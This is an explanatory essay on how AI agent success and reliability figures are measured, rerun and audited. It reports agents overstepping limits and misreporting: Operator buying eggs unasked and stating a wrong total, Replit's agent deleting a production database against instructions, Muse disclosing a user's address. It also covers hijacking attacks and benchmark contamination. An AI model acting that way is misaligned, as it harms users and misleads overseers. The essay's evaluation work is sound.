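# Self-reported and independently audited reliability figures for AI agents

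## Agents, reliability claims and who tests them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a customer database. For example, an agent can look up a customer's order and issue a refund, rather than just explain how to get one as a chatbot would. Companies that sell agents publish figures for how often the agents succeed, mostly from tests the companies ran themselves. University researchers, government institutes and specialist testing groups also measure the reliability of some agents.

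In a hypothetical example, a company that sells an agent for office work announces that the agent completed 380 of 400 tasks (95%) in live testing, with one attempt at each. Even if the announcement is true, it leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know.

If a company reports that its agent succeeded at 380 of 400 tasks, or 95%, the result depends partly on which tasks it attempted. Sending 400 calendar invitations is easier than reconciling 400 expense reports, and a company that picks the customers for its trial also picks, in effect, how hard the work will be. The result also depends on who judged the attempts, which could be the customers, the company's staff, a second language model, or the agent itself by announcing that it had finished. Exclusions can change the rate substantially. If the company set aside 30 further tasks because a tool was down or the customer gave up halfway,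 and those ought to count as failures, the rate is 380 of 430, or 88%. The company may also have run four trials and announced the best. The rate also doesn't show how serious the 20 failures were, and they might be badly formatted documents or emails to the wrong people.

A single attempt at each task also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability as how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs, and they measure it separately from average success. By that definition, the company has published a success rate but told its customers little about reliability.

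### One task from instruction to grade

One of the 400 tasks might be to move Thursday's budget meeting to an hour next week when all four participants are free, and to tell them the new time.

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies its prompts, its tools and the loop in which it works. To reschedule a meeting, for example, the model might request four calendars. The scaffold passes the request to the calendar program, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. The model then picks a new time, moves the entry, sends an email and stops. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that run from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. A loop ends when the agent judges that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

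Any test of an agent is therefore a test of a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. Small changes around the model can greatly affect the results. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is the safety document for an agent that uses a web browser and other programs by looking at the screen. It reports that on one task, loading a packaged piece of software and launching a server, the agent succeeded in 0% of attempts at first and 90% with more detailed prompts.

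The harness is the infrastructure that runs the test. It sets up the mail and calendar accounts, starts the agent, records what happens and passes the result on for grading. Its record of one attempt is the log, which should contain the instruction, every action, every tool reply and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because grading is also a source of error.

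The grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a fixed rule, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A sensible grader for the budget meeting would check that the new time is in all four people's calendars and that the email was sent. It would also pass an agent that deleted somebody's medical appointment to make room, unless the grader was written to check for that. Graders can also fail an agent that did well. In a simulated booking, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

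The success rate is the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful, here 380 out of 400. A percentage that looks like a success rate can instead be an average score. *PLE* (2026), short for *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam*, gives agents 85 engineering tasks in an office-like environment with documents, spreadsheets, mail, calendar and chat. The agent sees the instruction and the environment but no rubric, and has up to six hours. When it exits, the harness collects its files and grades them outside the agent's container, so the agent can never reach the grader or the model answers. Each task earns a score between 0 and 1, and the published percentage is the average. An agent could in principle score 60% without fully completing a single task.

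The sources use "harness" in two ways. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), the word comes from software testing, where it meant the scripts and infrastructure that run a program under controlled conditions. Many developers now also use it for the scaffold. *PLE* uses it in this second sense when it compares one model in seven "agent harnesses". The comparison separates the model's contribution to the score from that of the software around it.

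### Benchmark runs and live testing

One of the two main sources of company figures is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method. Benchmarks are often public and often written by someone outside the company. When Meta released its model Muse Spark in April 2026, it published benchmark scores that put the model close to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kahn (2026), reporting the release for Fortune, made the verdict conditional on the results holding up when independent experts tested them. Outsiders can repeat a benchmark run if they can get the tasks and the model.

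Live testing measures an agent on real users or real work. The tasks are ones people actually wanted done, but nobody can repeat them because doing a task changes the situation. Outsiders also depend on the company to learn that a live test happened. Before Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, employees tried it and posted about their experiences internally. Katie Paul of Reuters saw the posts and found mixed results. One employee had relied on the agent throughout a three-week honeymoon, while others reported serious security flaws, including a case in which an agent got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal photos. The posts are evidence from live use, which the public has only because somebody showed them to a reporter, but they don't provide a success rate because nobody was counting attempts.

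Some tests combine a fixed list of tasks with some of the realism of live use. For Operator, its browser agent, OpenAI wrote 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected users to set, such as purchases and email management. The realism of such a test depends on how well the company guesses what its customers will ask.

Many sellers publish neither kind of figure. Of the 30 prominent agents in the AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose, 9 had published results on capability benchmarks. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which describes the position at the end of 2025, adds that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no information about third-party testing for 23. Leon Staufer and colleagues, who ran the survey, used only public documents and did no testing themselves. Some of those companies may well have run tests whose results buyers cannot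 see.

### Rerunning a test, running a new one, auditing the claim

An outsider who doubts the 95% can do three quite different things about it.

One way to check a reliability figure is to rerun the test with the same agent, tasks and grader. A rerun can expose a misreported number, a lucky run or a setting that the company forgot to mention. Reruns are routine for public benchmarks, but mostly impossible for the office agent unless the company kept copies of the accounts as they stood before each task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, ran many models through existing benchmarks, mostly with scaffolds from earlier work. One of those scaffolds leaked data, which invalidated its results, and the team found this only by analysing the logs. The weakness of a rerun is that it repeats any flaws in the original test. Kirgis and colleagues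 found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a popular benchmark of airline customer service, and a faithful rerun would reproduce them all.

Another option is a new test, with tasks the company has not seen. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, used new attacks to test for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI's staff and red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK's AI Security Institute then devised attacks specifically for the upgraded model, and the success rate rose sharply, exposing a weakness that rerunning the old test would have missed.

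A new test may be weaker evidence about the company's claim than it seems, though. If a laboratory gives the office agent 200 tasks of its own and the agent completes 80%, the company can reply, perhaps correctly, that the laboratory's tasks were harder. Both figures could then be accurate, with the gap between them due to the difference in tasks.

An audit examines the claim itself. The auditor asks for a list of all the tasks that customers set during the trial, including any that the company excluded, and for the rule behind each exclusion. With the logs, the auditor can regrade a sample of the 380 successes and check how many still count as successes. The auditor also asks how many other trials the company ran. All of this can be done without running the agent, although an audit can include new tests. How much assurance an audit gives depends on how much the company lets the auditor see.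 Even an audit that confirmed the figure of 380 out of 400 exactly might not tell a law firm whether the agent can handle legal work.

### What "independent" can refer to

Companies and evaluators both like the word "independent", which can refer to who wrote the tests, who ran them, who paid for them or who decides whether to publish the results. An evaluation is often independent in some of these ways but not others. A company that runs a public benchmark uses tests that outsiders wrote, but its own employees choose the settings and decide whether to announce the score. The outsiders who write a test may also have a commercial interest in agents. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, created the airline benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues examined.

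OpenAI's testing of Operator before release was only partly independent. The company engaged external red teamers in twenty countries, but it vetted them, set the terms and wrote the published account of what they found. It gave them access only after running an exercise with its own staff and adding safeguards. It advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases.

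I would not dismiss such work, but the right to publish seems the easiest of the four to overlook.

 An evaluator who needs the company's consent before publishing can find a serious fault that no customer ever reads about.

### An agent that passed its tests

Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. A buyer who gives the office agent 10,000 tasks a month should expect about 500 failures if the 95% figure holds, and has to decide who will catch them. An insurer covering those failures, or a regulator deciding whether an agent may handle benefit claims, needs to know what each failure costs as well as how many there are.

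Safety decisions also depend on success rates, but for these a low score is reassuring. OpenAI rated Operator "Low" for biological risk after it completed 1% of a set of tasks in which an agent helps with laboratory design. An agent that scored this low because of a poorly designed scaffold would get the same rating.

Operator is also a well-documented case of an agent that did well in its maker's tests and then failed in use. Rabanser and colleagues list it alongside Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

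OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a preview for a limited group of users. In an earlier test on 100 prompts, before any safeguards were in place, the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI's main remedy was to have the agent ask the user before any action with consequences, such as a purchase. It estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

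About two weeks after the release, according to the date in the AI Incident Database's *Operator* entry, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked the agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He described what happened in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Fowler had logged the agent in to grocery services that held a saved credit card and had walked away from the computer. Without asking him, the agent bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $31.43, including fees and tip. It then reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

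The egg purchase was consistent with the published figure. An agent that asks 92% of the time fails to ask 8% of the time. If every purchase carried that risk, a user who made ten would have a 57% chance of at least one going through without being asked. The system card's discussion of harmful requests also includes a warning that a perfect score in evaluation does not guarantee the same performance in deployment.

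In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator and repeated the same confirmation test. The confirmation rate rose from 92% to 94%, and the new version asked for confirmation before 100% of the financial transactions in the test set. The company did not say how many financial transactions the set included.

Agents still overstep in this way. In September 2026, a YouTuber, Matt Robb, let Meta's Muse manage some Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. By Robb's account in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, the agent gave out his home address without permission, accepted a low offer and told the buyer to come when Robb was away. Meta had built in a second agent to monitor Muse's planned actions and make it ask first in certain cases. Robb's and Fowler's stories each describe one user's experience, and neither yields a failure rate, because that requires counting successful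 attempts as well.

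## How a success rate is produced

An agent's success rate depends on how testers choose the tasks, the scaffold, the computer and network the agent works on, the connection to the model, the number of attempts, the grader, what to exclude and which figure to announce. Two testers can make all these choices in good faith and still publish different percentages for the same model.

These choices matter much less for a plain exam. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and testers word the instructions in different ways. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, tried several prompts and settings on one OpenAI model. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and with so few questions, chance could explain that spread. Developers' published scores for this exam also match independent runs. An agent needs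 tools, a working computer and many calls to the model, so tests of agents can differ in many more ways.

### Tasks

Many of the measurements below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. SWE-Bench Pro uses the same format with longer tasks and more programming languages.

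A harder selection of tasks can lower a score sharply. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks, along with a hard set of 51. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the full set but only 58.8% of the hard set, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 solved 93.2% of the full set and 88.2% of the hard set. Google could truthfully advertise a small lead on the full set, and Anthropic could advertise a large lead on the hard set, although the two models also ran in different scaffolds.

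Readers can tell which tasks were chosen if the benchmark is public and the company states the version. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, now uses software-style version numbers, and a change in the first digit means that testers must rerun their agents. Version 4.0 dropped the tasks that the latest models, large and small, all solved five times out of five. Removing easy tasks lowers scores even if no agent has become worse. Buyers of the office agent get only the total of 400, without a version number or task list.

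### Scaffold

On SWE-bench Verified, switching only the scaffold changes the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on results.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data, produced a larger gap. The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard first reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini got 78% with the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. An older model, Opus 4.1, scored almost 10 points higher in the Princeton scaffold than in Claude Code. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team says it is unsure of the cause, but one of its guesses is that the newer models are better tuned to Anthropic's product.

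Experiments on later models have also found large effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Changing only the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds, contrary to the preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

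Other comparisons found much smaller differences between scaffolds. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured differences of 0 to 8 points with the same model, and chance could explain all but the largest. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ranks three models in the same order under each of three scaffolds. These results don't suggest a rule for predicting the size of the effect. According to *Beyond Final Scores*, GPT-5.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. But in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex.

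Some apparent scaffold effects are also partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate with simulated shop customers varied by 27 percentage points across four scaffolds. Each scaffold was tested once on each of 15 tasks, so the gap is four tasks, and chance could account for about two of them.

A scaffold can also make an agent much more expensive to run for a small gain. Vats and Golev found that the amount of text a model processed per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds. On one web-browsing benchmark in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two points.

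Readers cannot see any of this unless the company names the scaffold and its settings. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that this disclosure should be required, because the published number is normally labeled with only the model's name.

### Environment

A coding agent usually works inside a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, whereas the leaderboard's host allowed brief overruns.

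Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict limits to none, and the score rose by 6 points. Tripling the resources cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but didn't clearly change the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the score rose because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution.

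The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers document and match their setups. A buyer can't tell from a percentage how much memory an agent had or whether it had network access, which lets some agents look up the answers. When Cursor, which sells a coding agent, restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

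### Model access

Testers reach most models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, Sierra's customer-service benchmark, between its own API and the standard format that many testers use. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. Epoch AI, which collected both figures, warns that the wrong connection can make a model look less capable than it is.

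Evaluators testing a model with downloadable weights also have to choose a host, because many companies offer the same model. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, and some cut answers short. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts handled a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish soon after a release.

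*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers swapped the model behind an unchanged name without notice, which even a careful tester may miss. Most of these service faults lower the score. A developer testing on its own dedicated hardware can avoid many of them, so an outside tester's lower figure may partly reflect a worse connection to the model.

A tester also chooses the model's reasoning effort. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons on the Princeton leaderboard.

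### Number of attempts

Models vary from run to run, and most papers on agents report a single run per task. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. It still varied at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output.

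The reader needs to know the number of runs and whether the score is the average across runs, the best run's result, or the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt.

### Grader

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is meant to catch errors in tests and their grading. The checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and outcome validity, which means that a pass from the grader shows that the agent really completed the task. It also covers what the benchmark's makers report, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and baselines for comparison.

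Tau-bench shows why a success rate needs a baseline. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that does not permit changes. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns only empty replies also passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set. An agent using GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored 35% on the same set.

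The office agent could benefit in the same way. If some of the 400 requests were impossible and the grader checked only that nothing had gone wrong in the calendar, it would count those requests as successes for an agent that did nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Some flaws raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its tests varied the input's values but not its shape. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks. This lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points.

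#### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad tasks from an earlier benchmark, and three software engineers reviewed each candidate task. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. That percentage applies only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with, but 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

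Many of the flawed tests required details that were not in the instructions. In one task, the tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that repaired the program correctly but gave the function another name would fail. In another, the agent received a description of one bug, but the tests covered three.

OpenAI also found contamination in the form of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recalling details of some tasks or their original solutions, which had evidently been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. Readers can't tell from the final percentage how much unfair tests lowered it or remembered answers raised it.

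OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation within months. Its follow-up audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review.

In the repaired version, released in October, Dan and colleagues fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% of the original set. Their count is broader than OpenAI's because it includes tasks with modest changes to the grading software as well as tasks that no agent could fairly pass. When they rewrote an instruction after confirming a fault, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, now solves 99.4% of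 the repaired set.

#### Automated auditing

Expert reviews are slow. The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave much of this work to an agent in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their system gathers the instructions, tests and computer setup for each task. An auditing agent then looks for unclear instructions, environments that don't match the task, and faulty grading. It rates each problem as major or minor, cites the relevant file and suggests a repair. It can also read the logs of earlier attempts.

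The system examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them. For benchmarks of agents and tool use, the share was 20.6%. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Human reviewers checked a sample of 56 major findings and judged 73% fully correct, or 91% if partly correct findings count. The auditor misses problems as well, and independently found 14 of the 21 that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed in their benchmark. The 25.7% share is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. I would use such a system to choose which tasks a person should examine, not delete everything it flags.

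After Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old order and the new. The faulty version would therefore have worked almost as well for choosing the best of the 19, but it could have given a badly wrong estimate of how often an agent fails.

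Strong agents tend to expose benchmark errors that weaker agents never reached. When the Princeton team built CORE-Bench, the best agent scored about 20%. Opus 4.5 later solved some tasks by valid methods that the designers had not expected, and the grader marked them wrong. After the team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that had become impossible, Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95%. A reader could not have found these errors from the original percentage without the tasks and the agent's answers.

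### Exclusions

OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page estimates the effect of the 16 problems Epoch excludes. GPT-5 Mini would score 59.8% without them, compared with 59.9% on the full set. An agent could gain at most 3.2 points, if it solved every other problem and none of those 16. The same calculation gives a maximum of 4.6 points for the 23 problems missing from OpenAI's runs. These effects are small, and readers can calculate the limit because both organizations disclosed how many problems they ran.

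Testers have more discretion over how to count crashes, as with the 30 tasks that the office agent's seller might have set aside. A tester can honestly count crashed attempts as failures, drop them or rerun them. Epoch AI counted connection errors as failures when it compared hosting companies, but it normally reruns the affected tasks before publishing a model's score. Dropping crashed attempts may make an agent look more reliable than it is, since Anthropic found that most crashed attempts in its experiment were on track to fail.

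### Reporting

The last choice is how much of this to publish with the percentage. Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified gives the prompt, the tools, the number of excluded tasks, the limits on the model's output and a dated list of changes. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits. The models' scores improved significantly, so the default graph shows only results from the new version. Without a record of the upgrade, a reader comparing scores from January and March could wrongly attribute the improvement to the model.

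After its experience with CORE-Bench, the Princeton team urged AI companies to name the scaffold behind every score and observed that most do not.

### Tuning the product and comparing the models

Companies have a legitimate reason to tune a scaffold to their own model, because customers don't buy a model in a standard scaffold. A standard scaffold allows a fair comparison between models because it holds the surrounding software constant. But the 42% that Opus 4.5 scored in Princeton's standard scaffold would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to use Claude Code to reproduce scientific papers.

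The advantage of a developer's own setup is often modest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models on SWE-bench Verified are 2 to 4 points higher than those from a widely used open scaffold. It attributes the gap to choices such as the prompts and the method of selecting among candidate answers. Epoch AI recommends using standard scaffolds to compare models, and using leading products to find out what is currently possible. It also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

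I think tuning is fair when customers receive the version the company tested. The 95% for the office agent would be misleading if engineers had adjusted its prompts for each customer in the trial and ordinary buyers got no such help. Even a fair score for the product may not apply to a buyer's own setup because, as Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out, customers add their own instructions, private code and extensions.

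The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, ran every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same plain scaffold, which offers only a command line. CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* to see whether it could reproduce OpenAI's figures.

| Model | CAIS, plain scaffold | CAIS, Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
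| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not given | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not given | 51.6% |

For the smallest OpenAI model, the scaffold explains almost all of the 15-point gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in the plain scaffold than in Anthropic's own report, so outside testing doesn't always produce the lower number. Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in CAIS's uniform test, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures.

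Success rates can differ even when nobody has misreported anything. CAIS disclosed its hardware, gave each agent up to 100 minutes per task, and blocked access to the code-hosting site where agents could find the original fixes. With Codex, GPT-5.4 still scored 3 points below OpenAI's figure, a gap small enough that hardware or random variation in a single run could explain it.

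## What repeated runs show that an average hides

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how dependably they repeat a success.

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has the same expected average score as one that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks.

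For the erratic agent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Eight failures in a row are so unlikely that its pass@8 is almost 100%. Repeated runs don't change the steady agent's results, so both its figures stay at 80%.

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an outcome consistency score. They compute (2p − 1)^2 for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)^2 = 0.36. The steady agent scores 1 because its p is either 1 or 0 on every task.

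| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Whether the steady agent is the better choice depends on whether failures can be caught before they do harm. If a quick check catches every failure, as a good test suite does for a computer program, the user can rerun the erratic agent until it succeeds, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. Rerunning the steady agent wouldn't help, because it fails the same fifth of the tasks every time. But when a mistake can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person, the steady agent is easier to manage once its owner has learned which tasks not to give it.

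The announcement reports that the office agent completed 380 of 400 tasks, with one attempt at each. If the agent has a 95% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 66%. If it always fails the same 5% of tasks and always completes the rest, its pass^8 is 95%. A customer who wants the same report every week for eight weeks can't tell from this result where between those two figures the agent falls.

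Testers have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran each question six times to estimate the chance of four correct answers in a row. Suppose a model answers correctly in five of the six runs. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates on average. Kelly and colleagues instead use the share of possible four-run sets that contain only correct answers, which is 5 of 15, or 33%. In general, with c successes in n runs, the estimates are C(c,k)/C(n,k) for pass^k and 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k) for pass@k, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

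### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency is one of four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must show how a system fails as well as how often. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The consistency score averages three parts. The first is outcome consistency. The second checks whether the agent used the same mix of actions in each run and whether it took them in the same order. The third is resource consistency, which falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more from run to run. An agent that succeeds every time may still be hard to budget for if one run costs fifty times as much as another.

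Robustness is the agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed details such as field names and date formats, and reworded each instruction in five ways. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the reworded instructions scores 0.75 for that part.

The researchers measured predictability by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than its failures. If the erratic agent always states 80%, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help a customer decide which results to check. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome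 (the Brier score), so it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The erratic agent would score 0.84. The steady agent would score 1 if it stated 100% for the tasks it had solved and 0% for the others.

To score safety, a language model checks the log of each attempt for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or an account change without an identity check. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 to 1.

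The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an agent scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 on the three included dimensions, for an overall score of 0.83, and does something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks. Including its safety score of 0.99 would raise the overall score to 0.87 despite the catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint on deployment.

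Rabanser and colleagues also argue that testing for compliance with rules would have given early warning of failures like Operator's unapproved purchase of eggs. But OpenAI had run such a test before it released Operator. Such a test prevents harm only if the company also decides what score is too low. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores of this kind for moving an agent from a trial into regular use.

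### Accuracy and reliability since 2024

The final version of their paper, for the ICML 2026 conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each model five times on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks with known errors. Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench, where the agent chooses among a fixed set of tools, and barely on GAIA, which involves open-ended work on the web.

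Part of this contrast comes from the scales. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Even a poor agent gets a fairly high reliability score, because robustness is measured against the agent's own ordinary performance and an agent that always fails counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 71.1% accuracy scored 0.71. The contrast is much smaller when measured by distance from a perfect score, which shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability between the lowest and highest scores.

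The results for the newest models on GAIA are harder to explain in this way. In its latest update, Princeton added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, and corrected mistakes in the consistency formula and the scaffold. All four models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The dimensions have also improved at different rates. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much more closely, but on GAIA it is no better at separating the tasks they got wrong from those they got right. Most models handle broken tools well, but several lose accuracy when a request is reworded. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Recent models break fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds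 are still the most common violation.

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one objection to this approach is that agents will become reliable anyway as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but point out that current agents are far from perfect, and that the difference between erratic and steady performance still matters at 80% accuracy. They also concede that consistency can be undesirable, for example in an agent that people use for brainstorming.

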